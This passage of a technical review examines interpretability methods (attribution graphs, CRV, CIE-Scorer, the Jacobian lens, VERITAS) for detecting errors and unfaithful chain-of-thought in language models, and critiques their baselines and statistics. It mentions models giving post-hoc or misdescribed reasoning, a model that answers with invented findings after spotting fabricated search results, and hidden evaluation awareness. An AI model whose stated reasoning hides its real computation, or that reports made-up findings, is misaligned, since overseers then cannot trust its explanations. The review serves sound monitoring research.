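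The errors of imitation add up from layer to layer. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between each MLP's real output and its imitation. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the earlier ones, at their values in the original run. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

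$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target $t$. These products are the edges of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible next tokens, and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders failed to imitate.

For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from those features to one that promotes "DAG". Suppose the feature for D has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 on the "DAG" feature, so it contributes 0.8. If the features for A and G contribute 0.5 and 0.6, the three contribute 1.9 in total.

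A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth.

The replacement model could reach the same output as the original model by a different route, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by switching off features in the original. The graph's values for how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but became less similar over the following layers. A graph is therefore a fairly good source of hypotheses, but researchers still have to check them by intervention.

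Fixing the attention patterns causes a more basic problem. The graph shows what information the model took from an earlier position but not why it attended to that position. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)" but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless. This matters particularly for chains of thought, because a model can use its earlier steps only by attending to them. A graph might show that a number came from step 2 without showing why the model used it instead of a number in a hint.

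Someone also has to work out what the features mean. Even for addition, where the researchers could check each feature on every pair of numbers up to 99, they mislabelled some features when they worked from examples of ordinary text. They thought one feature represented a sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a 6 and a 9. The verdict about 36 + 59 can depend on this distinction. Features are also often too specific. When the researchers collected twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them. They usually group related features by hand.

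Circuit-tracing tools are now widely available. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Neuronpedia hosts an interface for viewing the graphs and has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. But nobody can label the features of thousands of graphs by hand, so the automated methods summarise the graphs in other ways.

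### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) introduced Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which predicts whether a reasoning step is correct. Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, at most 128 of which are active on any token. For each step in a chain of thought, they built an attribution graph at the step's last token and kept the part that carries about 80% of the influence on the output.

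The researchers then reduce the graph to a list of statistics. Some describe the whole graph, such as the number of active features and the uncertainty of the next token. Others give the average and highest activations, the layers that contain the active features, how densely the nodes connect, and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output. A classifier made of many small decision trees learns from these statistics to separate correct steps from incorrect ones.

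The researchers tested CRV on logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They compared it with methods that use only the output probabilities and with two probes that take as input the residual stream averaged over the step's tokens. The values are AUROCs for detecting incorrect steps.

| Method | Logic | Arithmetic | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
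| Best method using output probabilities | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Better of the two probes | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |

The probes did so badly that they may have been a weak baseline. Only 0.2% of the 126,624 logic steps were incorrect, so a probe had to learn weights for 4,096 numbers from about 250 examples of an error. CRV's classifier had far fewer inputs. For logic and school maths, the probes worked best on the token embeddings, before the model had computed anything, which suggests that they learned little beyond which words tend to appear in wrong steps. An attention probe like the one Boppana and colleagues used on R1 would have been a stronger baseline.

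For arithmetic, the statistics on the graph's connections also matter less than those on activations and influence. Leaving out the connection statistics lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while leaving out those on activations and influence lowered it to 0.883.

CRV hardly works on kinds of problems it hasn't been trained on. When trained on arithmetic, it had an AUROC of 0.570 on school maths, and when trained on school maths, it did worse than chance on logic, at 0.458. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different patterns in different domains. Training on all three sets together largely fixed this for arithmetic and school maths.

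To show that these patterns have a causal role, the researchers corrected two errors by changing the activity of individual features. In one, the model had to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)). It correctly wrote that 5+9 is 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding the other 7. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers found an unusually active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected the other error by strengthening a multiplication feature that had been too weak.

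These are two selected examples, and suppressing a feature that promotes multiplication would presumably also stop the model from multiplying where it should. The examples show that the features can affect the answer, but they provide little evidence about the statistics that CRV uses to classify steps.

The multiplication example also shows why an error detector can't be used to detect unfaithful reasoning. A multiplication feature was strongly active when the model wrote "Multiply 7 by the result", so as far as the graph shows, the step was a mistake but faithfully described the computation. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, by contrast, gave correct arithmetic but misdescribed how the model computed the answer. Zhao and colleagues claim only to predict correctness.

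CRV's graph may not show the computation behind the step. A graph built at the step's last token explains how the model predicts what comes after the step. When the researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step in question, the AUROC fell to 0.860 for arithmetic and stayed the same for school maths. They suggest that the signs of a faulty computation are most fully developed at the end of the step. The graph there may also show the model processing the wrong result it has just written.

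### Two graphs for one chain of thought

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits to look for unfaithfulness itself. Its method, CIE-Scorer, turns each chain of thought into two graphs, one from traced circuits and one meant to represent the text, and uses the distance between them as the score. The paper uses the transcoders released with CRV and the same Llama model as Zhao and colleagues.

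Tracing every token of a long text takes too much memory, so the method first selects a few tokens in each sentence. It begins with the entropy of the model's prediction at each token:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is near zero where the model was almost certain what to write, and the method drops the tokens where it is lowest.

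A model can also be uncertain about unimportant words, so there is a second test. In "So the train travels 120 km", replacing "So" with "Then" changes nothing, but replacing "120" with "90" changes the sentence and probably the next step. For each remaining token, the method inserts an alternative and has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. It then measures two changes. $D_{\text{sent}}$ is the change in the sentence's meaning, according to a separate sentence encoder. $D_{\text{traj}}$ is the change in the model's predictions for what follows. Together they give a counterfactual necessity score, which the method combines with entropy:

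$$N = \lambda D_{\text{sent}} + (1-\lambda) D_{\text{traj}}, \qquad I = \tilde N\,(1 + \beta \tilde H)$$

The tildes mark values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within the sentence. With $\beta = 0.5$, a token with a necessity of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.6 scores $0.8 \times 1.3 = 1.04$, which is higher than the 0.945 for a token with a necessity of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.1. A token with zero necessity scores zero whatever its entropy.

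The method then traces one circuit per sentence, starting from the rightmost selected token and allowing only features at the selected tokens as sources. A graph neural network condenses the circuit into a single vector, which is the sentence's internal representation. In this type of network, each node repeatedly updates its vector using those of its neighbours.

For the external representation, the method averages the model's hidden states at layer 15 over all the sentence's tokens. A small network called an adaptor converts the average to the same number of dimensions as the circuit vector.

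Each side now has one vector $x_i$ per sentence, and the same rule turns either list of vectors into a graph:

$$A_{ij} = \mathbb{1}[j = i+1] + \gamma \max\big(0, \cos(x_i, x_j)\big) \quad \text{for } i<j$$

Each sentence gets an edge of weight 1 to the next sentence, plus extra weight on its edges to all later sentences according to how similar their vectors are. No edges go to earlier sentences. Finally, the method divides the weight of each edge by the total weight of all edges leaving the same sentence.

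### The distance and the training

To compare the graphs, Shen and colleagues use the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein (FGW) distance, which is the cost of the cheapest way to match the sentences of one graph with those of the other. Each of the $T$ sentences has a mass of $1/T$, and $\pi_{ik}$ is the mass that goes from sentence $i$ in the external graph to sentence $k$ in the internal one:

$$\text{FGW}_\alpha = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big[\alpha\,\big(A^{\text{ext}}_{ij} - A^{\text{int}}_{kl}\big)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert x^{\text{ext}}_i - x^{\text{int}}_k\rVert^2\Big]\,\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

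The part with $\alpha$ compares edges and measures differences in structure. The rest compares vectors and measures differences in features.

Take a chain of thought with two sentences and suppose the squared distances between their vectors are as follows:

| | Internal, sentence 1 | Internal, sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| External, sentence 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| External, sentence 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If the method matches each sentence with itself, half the mass travels a distance of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, so the feature part is 0.5. The edges are the same in both graphs, so the structure part is zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the score is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Matching the sentences crosswise would give 0.75, because the vectors are then further apart and the edge points the wrong way, so 0.25 is the minimum.

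The graph network and the adaptor learn from texts that human annotators have labelled as faithful ($y=0$) or unfaithful ($y=1$). For a text with score $s$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-y)\,s + y\,\max(0,\ m - s)$$

where $m$ is the smallest distance that unfaithful texts should have. Suppose $m$ is 1 and the two-sentence text above scores 0.25. If the annotators called it faithful, the loss is 0.25 and training pulls the two graphs together. If they called it unfaithful, the loss is 0.75 and training pushes them apart. In use, the method flags a text as unfaithful if its score is above a threshold chosen on separate validation data.

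### Accuracy, cost and transfer

The texts come from FaithCoT-Bench, an earlier collection of human-labeled chains of thought by Shen and colleagues. It covers logic puzzles (Logic-QA), questions that invite common misconceptions (Truthful-QA), algebra problems (AQuA) and difficult biomedical questions (HLE-Bio). They compared CIE-Scorer with eleven other methods and reported accuracy and F1, both in percent. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are unfaithful with the share of all unfaithful texts that the method catches, and is high only if both shares are high.

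| Dataset | CIE-Scorer, accuracy | Best other method, accuracy | CIE-Scorer, F1 | Best other method, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-QA | 69.0 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Truthful-QA | 78.0 | 68.0 | 71.5 | 67.3 |
| AQuA | 77.0 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0 | 70.2 | 79.7 | 76.2 |

CIE-Scorer has the best result in every column of the results table. The paper's text reports a 5.4-point gain in accuracy on AQuA, but the table shows 77.0 against 73.7, a gain of 3.3 points. In five of the eight comparisons, the strongest competitor was an LLM judge with a detailed scoring guide.

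The smaller gains may be due to chance. Shen and colleagues don't give the sizes of their test sets, but on Truthful-QA the accuracies of all the methods that don't use circuits are consistent with a set of 90 texts. At that size, an accuracy of 78% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points. But no whole number of correct verdicts out of 90 gives 78.0%. All the accuracies for CIE-Scorer and CRV are whole percentages, so Shen and colleagues either rounded them or tested the circuit methods on different texts. If they used different texts, the comparison in the table is less direct than it looks.

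The savings over CRV are clearer. CRV ran out of memory on Logic-QA and HLE-Bio, even on a graphics card with 80 GB. On the other two datasets, CIE-Scorer reduced the running time by 67.6% (Truthful-QA) and 46.7% (AQuA), and was also more accurate. Over all four, it traced 62 to 69% fewer tokens and used roughly half as much memory at its peak. (The paper doesn't explain how it measured CRV's peak on the datasets where CRV failed.)

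Shen and colleagues also trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on another. They divided its F1 by that of a detector trained on the target dataset. Training on Truthful-QA gave a ratio of 0.905 on Logic-QA, and training on HLE-Bio gave 1.036 on Logic-QA and 0.825 on Truthful-QA. Most of the ratios involving AQuA were below 0.5. When AQuA is the target, a ratio of 0.5 would be an F1 of 36.4, slightly below the 37.4 the paper reports for random guessing.

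The detector transfers well between the other datasets, which suggests that it learned something more general than the quirks of one set of questions. But what it learned about unfaithful reasoning seems not to apply to algebra, where the steps are the most explicit. If the score measured how far a text departs from the computation behind it, it should work on algebra too.

### What the two graphs have in common

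Shen and colleagues describe the score as a discrepancy between the model's internal computation and its stated reasoning. Several features of the method make this description doubtful.

The vectors in CIE-Scorer's external graph are hidden states from the middle of the model, which can contain information missing from the text, such as the hints that Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe recovered. Traces of a hint that the written reasoning omits may therefore appear in the external vectors as well as in the circuits. CIE-Scorer compares two summaries of the same internal states, one made with transcoders and the other by averaging. A sentence encoder that takes only the words as input would be a better source for the external vectors, and the method already uses one to select tokens.

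The internal graph links sentences by their order and the similarity of their vectors, so its edges don't show how information flowed from one sentence to another. A graph network produces each vector by condensing the traced edges in that sentence's circuit. Two sentences about the same quantity can have similar vectors even if the model never used one to write the other. The circuits can't show whether it did, because each one includes only sources from its own sentence.

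This restriction also excludes the kind of evidence that made circuit tracing useful for studying faithfulness. When Claude worked backwards from a user's hint, the hint influenced a number in the middle of the reasoning. A circuit that includes the prompt can show that influence, but CIE-Scorer's circuits include the selected tokens around the number and leave out the features at the hint.

Another problem is that the circuits explain only the tokens of the rationale, not the answer. Suppose a model settles on option B at once and then writes four sentences in support of it. The circuits may accurately describe how the model produced each sentence, and each sentence may match its circuit, but the reasoning would still be post-hoc because the answer didn't depend on it. To detect this, researchers would need to know what the answer depended on.

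### Learned and untrained distances

The most serious doubt about CIE-Scorer concerns its training. It learns from annotators' labels how to convert the traced circuit and the written reasoning into vectors, and therefore also how far apart those vectors should be. CC-SHAP and CaF instead apply fixed formulas to measured influences, so annotators' opinions of a text can't affect the scores.

A learned distance can separate the labels without comparing anything. Suppose the graph network ignored the circuits and produced the same vector $c$ for every sentence. The feature part of the score would then depend only on

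$$\lVert P(x^{\text{ext}}) - c\rVert^2$$

where $P$ is the adaptor. Training could teach the adaptor to place hidden states near $c$ if they are typical of faithful texts and far from $c$ if they aren't. The result would be an ordinary probe on hidden states, although its output would still be called a distance. The reverse could also happen, with the circuits doing all the work and the external side contributing nothing.

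Shen and colleagues' eleven comparisons don't include an obvious one, a plain probe trained on the layer-15 hidden states with the same labels. The poor results from probes in Zhao and colleagues' study are only weak evidence that it would do badly, because those probes looked for errors, which were rare, and probes for related properties have worked much better in other studies.

The paper's ablations, in which the researchers removed or simplified one component at a time, provide a partial reply. These are the average drops over the four datasets, in percentage points:

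| Change | Drop in accuracy | Drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Select tokens by entropy alone | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Select tokens by counterfactual necessity alone | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Remove the edges between neighbouring sentences | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Remove the edges based on similarity | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Remove the graph network | 10.0 | 9.6 |

(The averages follow from the scores in the paper's ablation table. Its text gives larger drops in accuracy, up to 15.3%, which don't agree with that table. The table also seems to have the labels for AQuA and HLE-Bio the wrong way round.)

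Token selection affects only the circuits, since the external vectors average over all the tokens of a sentence. If the detector had not used the circuits, selecting different tokens would have made no difference. The 10-point drop is therefore good evidence that CIE-Scorer is not merely a probe on hidden states, although some of the drop could be noise because the test sets are small.

It is harder to rule out that the circuits alone account for CIE-Scorer's accuracy. CRV, which classifies texts by their circuits alone, was 68.0% accurate on Truthful-QA and 63.0% on AQuA, compared with 78.0% and 77.0% for CIE-Scorer. But the two methods also differ in how they choose tokens and summarise graphs, so the gap doesn't show that the external side helped. None of the ablations removes the external side or the circuits entirely, so the results don't show whether comparing the two works better than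 using one of them.

### Different kinds of unfaithful text

In what may be their best argument, Shen and colleagues also split the score into its two parts and correlated each with the kind of unfaithfulness. FaithCoT-Bench distinguishes between post-hoc reasoning and spurious chains, in which each step looks coherent but the steps don't properly connect the question to the answer.

| Kind of text | Correlation with feature part | Correlation with structure part |
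|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Spurious chain | 0.24 | 0.61 |

The loss treats all unfaithful texts alike, so training didn't directly teach the detector to distinguish these two. The pattern also makes some sense, because the connections between steps are at fault in a spurious chain, and a difference in the edges could reflect this.

The size of the structure part is puzzling, however. With two sentences it is always zero if each sentence is matched with itself, because dividing by the sum gives the only edge a weight of 1 in both graphs. With three sentences and $\gamma = 0.5$, the edge from the first to the second has a weight between 2/3 and 1 in either graph, so the structure part can't exceed 0.025. It stays below 0.05 for longer texts. Yet the average that Shen and colleagues report for spurious chains in AQuA is 0.35. (They use the letter $\lambda$ for both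 $\gamma$ and the weight in the necessity score, and list a single value of 0.5 for AQuA.)

One explanation is that the optimal matching often paired sentences out of order, which increases the structure part. The paper includes an unfaithful example where this happened. But if the vectors caused the mismatched pairs, the structure part would indirectly measure a difference in features. Another explanation is that the reported values are on a different scale. The paper's formulas for the two parts omit the matching weights $\pi$, so the values can't be compared with the score.

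A control with mismatched pairs would test more directly whether CIE-Scorer compares a text with its circuits. Researchers could give a trained detector the hidden states of one faithful text and the circuits of another faithful text of the same length. The score should rise sharply if it depends on whether the text agrees with its own circuits. If the score stays low, the detector has learned separately what the hidden states and the circuits of faithful texts look like.

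CIE-Scorer could also be trained without the faithfulness labels. The graph network and the adaptor would instead learn from many unlabelled texts to recognise which circuit belongs to which sentence. If both networks were then fixed, a higher distance for unfaithful texts would be real evidence of a discrepancy, because the labels would have played no part in defining the distance. This distance would probably classify texts less accurately, because it would also respond to harmless differences that the labels teach CIE-Scorer to ignore.

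Neither change would connect the circuits to the answer. To do that, researchers would have to trace the answer itself and check whether the influences on it pass through the written steps or come straight from the question. The final letter is a poor place to start, because if the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the graph for the next "B" will probably show little more than the model copying it, much as in the World War II example. Researchers would first have to find the point at which B became the model's answer, which may come before any of the reasoning. Even there, the crucial step may lie in the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given.

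## Reading hidden states as vocabulary and tracking them through the reasoning

Circuit tracing requires trained transcoders and someone to work out what their features mean. Converting activations into words from the model's vocabulary makes them readable with less work. It also helps put the activations and the written reasoning in a common space, since the reasoning consists of the same words. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which does the conversion with one matrix per layer. VERITAS, published that October, uses the lens to track activations through a chain of thought and predict whether the text is faithful.

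### From an activation to a list of words

To turn its last layer's vector into words, a language model multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Researchers can apply the same matrix to a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens, but the results get worse in earlier layers, which store information in different coordinates. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, therefore estimate how a small change in a middle layer carries through to the last one:

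$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final vector changes when a number in the earlier vector changes slightly. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix what an activation generally makes the model write with how that prompt happens to use it, so the researchers average over 1,000 prompts. They then read an activation with

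$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before its output. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation disposes the model to write, either next or later on.

Suppose vectors had only two entries. The last layer uses the first entry for "spider" and the second for "eight", and a middle layer uses the first for "eight" and the second for "spider". A middle-layer activation of (1, 3) then mostly represents "spider". The logit lens would give "spider" a score of 1 and "eight" a score of 3. The J-lens matrix first swaps the two entries, so "spider" gets a score of 3.

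Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens showed it in the middle layers. Neuronpedia demonstrates the lens with a similar question on an open Qwen model.

### Evidence that the words matter

Each word's J-lens direction is a row of $W_U J_\ell$. To test whether Sonnet used "spider" to reach its answer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered "6". They made similar swaps on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The new answer matched the swapped-in step in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

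Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the model worked out the answer from the new step, and that the swap didn't just change the answer directly through a little of "6" contained in the direction for "ant".

The researchers also tested whether the J-lens directions affect the answer more than the rest of the activation does. For 90 questions, they built a representation of the intermediate step without using the lens, then split it into a combination of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when they held the J-lens part fixed.

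The lens can also reveal what a response omits. An auditing agent gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic, and the model ignored them and reported different, invented findings. As the model processed the fabricated results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it and left the results out for that reason. They report no swap or deletion for this case, so there is better evidence that the model recognised the attempt than that this recognition affected its response.

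### What the lens can miss

A model can use information that doesn't pass through the J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines at the right width with no number visible in the lens, though numbers appeared when the researchers asked for the character count. A model may therefore be using information even when the corresponding word is missing from the lens. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see a parallel with Claude's false account of how it adds.

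Written reasoning may also leave less to find in the hidden states. When the researchers deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, Sonnet's performance on school maths problems fell much less with a chain of thought than without one. They think this is because the model writes down results it would otherwise have to hold internally.

The lens also has technical limits. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the list doesn't show how its words relate to each other. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and some from later layers make no sense either. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Liu, 2026) shows that the method favours "coherent features", roughly directions along which a small change grows in a consistent way. This fits with the averaging, which would tend to cancel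 effects that vary with context.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. But in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he says he expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and he recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses.

How well a lens-based detector works also depends on its word list. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used lists of J-lens words to predict whether a model had recognised a test without saying so. The list based on Anthropic's readout had a median AUROC of 0.531 over four benchmarks, barely above chance, while an extended list reached 0.717.

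### How VERITAS chooses its words

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, let labelled examples determine the words. They used Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and fitted a J-lens for each on 1,000 short Wikipedia sequences. (Their formula sums over later positions where the one above averages. According to *REVEAL* (2026), Anthropic's released code does the same. The difference is mainly one of scale, which the cosines below ignore.)

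VERITAS first puts texts of different lengths into a common format. It records the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses, divides the chain of thought into five equal phases, and averages the activations within each phase. This gives one vector $\bar h_{\ell,p}$ for each layer $\ell$ and phase $p$.

To find out how faithful and unfaithful texts differ, Wang and colleagues took questions that had at least one of each and formed pairs. Comparing two texts about the same question is meant to cancel out the topic. In each layer and phase, they averaged the differences over the questions $q$:

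$$\Delta_{\ell,p} = \text{mean}_q\big(\bar h^{\text{faithful}}_{q,\ell,p} - \bar h^{\text{unfaithful}}_{q,\ell,p}\big)$$

This contrast direction is a vector, and the J-lens makes it readable. For every word $w$ in a fixed list of 2,048 candidates, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between its J-lens direction $j_{\ell,w}$ and the contrast:

$$s_{\ell,p,w} = \cos(j_{\ell,w},\ \Delta_{\ell,p})$$

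Anchors are the words with the highest positive scores in each layer and phase (five in one part of the paper, eight in another). For example, if the activations of faithful texts point more towards "check" in layer 20 and the last phase, "check" can become an anchor there.

To interpret the anchors, Wang and colleagues sorted them by hand into four groups, along with the words that align with the opposite, unfaithful direction. The classifier doesn't use these groups.

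| Group | Examples | Where the words are prominent |
|---|---|---|
| Context | context, question, prompt, fact | Faithful texts throughout, unfaithful texts only early on |
| Checking | check, verify, error, evidence | Faithful texts, increasingly in later phases and deeper layers |
| Explanation | explain, justify, reasoning | Unfaithful texts |
| Reporting | answer, conclusion, report | Unfaithful texts |

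Wang and colleagues suggest that unfaithful reasoning loses touch with the question and turns into explaining and reporting.

### Map, Profile and Dynamics

For a new chain of thought, VERITAS computes the cosine similarity $r_{\ell,p,w}$ between each averaged activation and each anchor's direction. It then summarises these values in three ways.

**Map** records how strong the anchors are in each layer and phase. It averages the similarities of the anchors chosen there, weighted by their scores $s$. For example, if "check" has a score of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2, and "statement" has a score of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.4, Map's value is $0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.25$.

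**Profile** records each anchor's strength as a single number, its average similarity over the layers and phases for which the researchers chose it.

**Dynamics** describes how the similarities change. For consecutive phases, it computes

$$c_{\ell,p} = \cos\big(r_{\ell,p} - r_{\ell,p-1},\ r_{\ell,p-1} - r_{\ell,p-2}\big)$$

where $r_{\ell,p}$ is the list of similarities for all anchors, and it does the same for consecutive layers. With two anchors, a path from (0.1, 0.1) through (0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.1) continues in the same direction and gives 1. If the path returned to (0.1, 0.1), the result would be −1. Dynamics doesn't record which words changed or by how much.

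The three sets contain 554 numbers per text for Qwen3 and 445 for Llama. Like the simple probe that predicts answer (A), the classifier is a logistic regression. It combines these numbers into a probability that the text is faithful.

On BonaFide with Qwen3, Map shows that similarity to the anchors peaks around layers 22 and 23 in faithful texts and near layer 17 in unfaithful ones. Similarity is also higher overall in the faithful texts, as expected, because the researchers chose the anchors for this difference. On AQuA, the two kinds of text have indistinguishable similarities in the later layers for the first 30% of the reasoning. After that, the similarities level off in faithful texts and keep falling in unfaithful ones.

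### Results on five datasets

Wang and colleagues used BonaFide and the four FaithCoT-Bench datasets on which Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer. In BonaFide, the model followed a misleading hint, and the label depends on whether the text discloses this. Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful texts. Because 87.5% of BonaFide's 1,016 texts are unfaithful, a detector that flagged every text as unfaithful would have an ordinary accuracy of 87.5% there but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

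VERITAS averaged 0.749 across the datasets with Qwen3 and 0.737 with Llama. The best other methods averaged 0.655 (tracing the probability of the answer through the text) and 0.644 (a probe on the last token). The next table compares VERITAS with the best other method on each dataset.

| Model and dataset | VERITAS, balanced accuracy | Best other | VERITAS, AUROC | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
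| Qwen3, BonaFide | 0.852 | 0.819 | 0.883 | 0.898 |
| Qwen3, AQuA | 0.765 | 0.730 | 0.840 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3, LogiQA | 0.719 | 0.709 | 0.744 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3, TruthfulQA | 0.768 | 0.726 | 0.804 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3, HLE-Bio | 0.641 | 0.552 | 0.673 | 0.577 |
| Llama, BonaFide | 0.884 | 0.789 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Llama, AQuA | 0.720 | 0.677 | 0.758 | 0.748 |
| Llama, LogiQA | 0.688 | 0.622 | 0.645 | 0.635 |
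| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0.773 | 0.709 | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| Llama, HLE-Bio | 0.621 | 0.558 | 0.627 | 0.622 |

VERITAS has the higher balanced accuracy in every row, but its lead in AUROC is often tiny and never exceeds 0.022 with Llama. On BonaFide with Qwen3, a plain probe that averages its outputs over all tokens has the higher AUROC. The advantage of VERITAS is mostly that it does fairly well across datasets, while its closest competitor changes from one dataset to the next. The exception is HLE-Bio, which has only 161 texts and on which even VERITAS is weak.

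AUROC is probably a fairer measure here than balanced accuracy, which depends on the threshold. Wang and colleagues weighted the two classes equally when training VERITAS but not when training the probes. On a dataset where most texts are unfaithful, an unweighted probe will tend to classify too many texts as unfaithful, even if it ranks them well. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues also report the VERITAS configuration with the highest balanced accuracy, and they don't mention using separate data to choose it.

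The probes were also limited to a single layer (layer 10 of 36 in Qwen3 and layer 9 of 32 in Llama), and the researchers didn't try others. The LLM judges were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and averaged only 0.54, close to chance. In Shen and colleagues' study, by contrast, an LLM judge was often the strongest competitor.

### What the feature sets and the anchors contribute

All three feature sets work on their own. These are the balanced accuracies, with the four FaithCoT-Bench datasets averaged:

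| Features | Qwen3, BonaFide | Qwen3, FaithCoT-Bench | Llama, BonaFide | Llama, FaithCoT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 0.814 | 0.684 | 0.841 | 0.640 |
| Profile | 0.819 | 0.705 | 0.838 | 0.629 |
| Dynamics | 0.840 | 0.668 | 0.833 | 0.643 |
| Dynamics and Map | 0.813 | 0.703 | 0.867 | 0.696 |
| All three | 0.848 | 0.723 | 0.884 | 0.697 |

Profile is the easiest of the three sets to read because each of its numbers corresponds to a word. Adding it to the other two raises the score by 0.035 and 0.020 for Qwen3 and by 0.017 and 0.001 for Llama. Differences this small are hard to interpret, since the full version's average for Qwen3 on FaithCoT-Bench is 0.723 in this comparison but 0.695 in the paper's analysis of layers.

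The ablations leave out the most informative comparison, which would replace the anchors with random words from the candidate list. If random words did nearly as well, the anchors' meanings would explain little of the classifier's success. Training the same logistic regression directly on the averaged activations would show whether converting them into words helps.

In the transfer experiments, the researchers took anchors from one FaithCoT-Bench dataset and retrained only the classifier on another. VERITAS kept 97 to 99% of its balanced accuracy. This could mean that the anchors are largely general, as the researchers conclude, or that the choice of anchors hardly matters.

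Without retraining, VERITAS kept 88 to 90% of its balanced accuracy. These percentages make the method look better than it is, because random guessing already scores 0.5. A fall from 0.72 to 0.64, which is 89% of 0.72, removes more than a third of the advantage over guessing. The two versions of VERITAS kept 86 and 87% of their AUROC, hardly more than the last-token probe's 85%.

Wang and colleagues also applied a classifier trained on Llama's activations to Qwen3's, after merging each model's layers into the same number of stages. With seven stages, the classifier kept 81% of the balanced accuracy, which works out to about 0.56. With three stages, it kept 89%, or about 0.60. Dynamics transferred best, perhaps because it ignores the size of the changes.

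### Whether the labels leaked into the anchors

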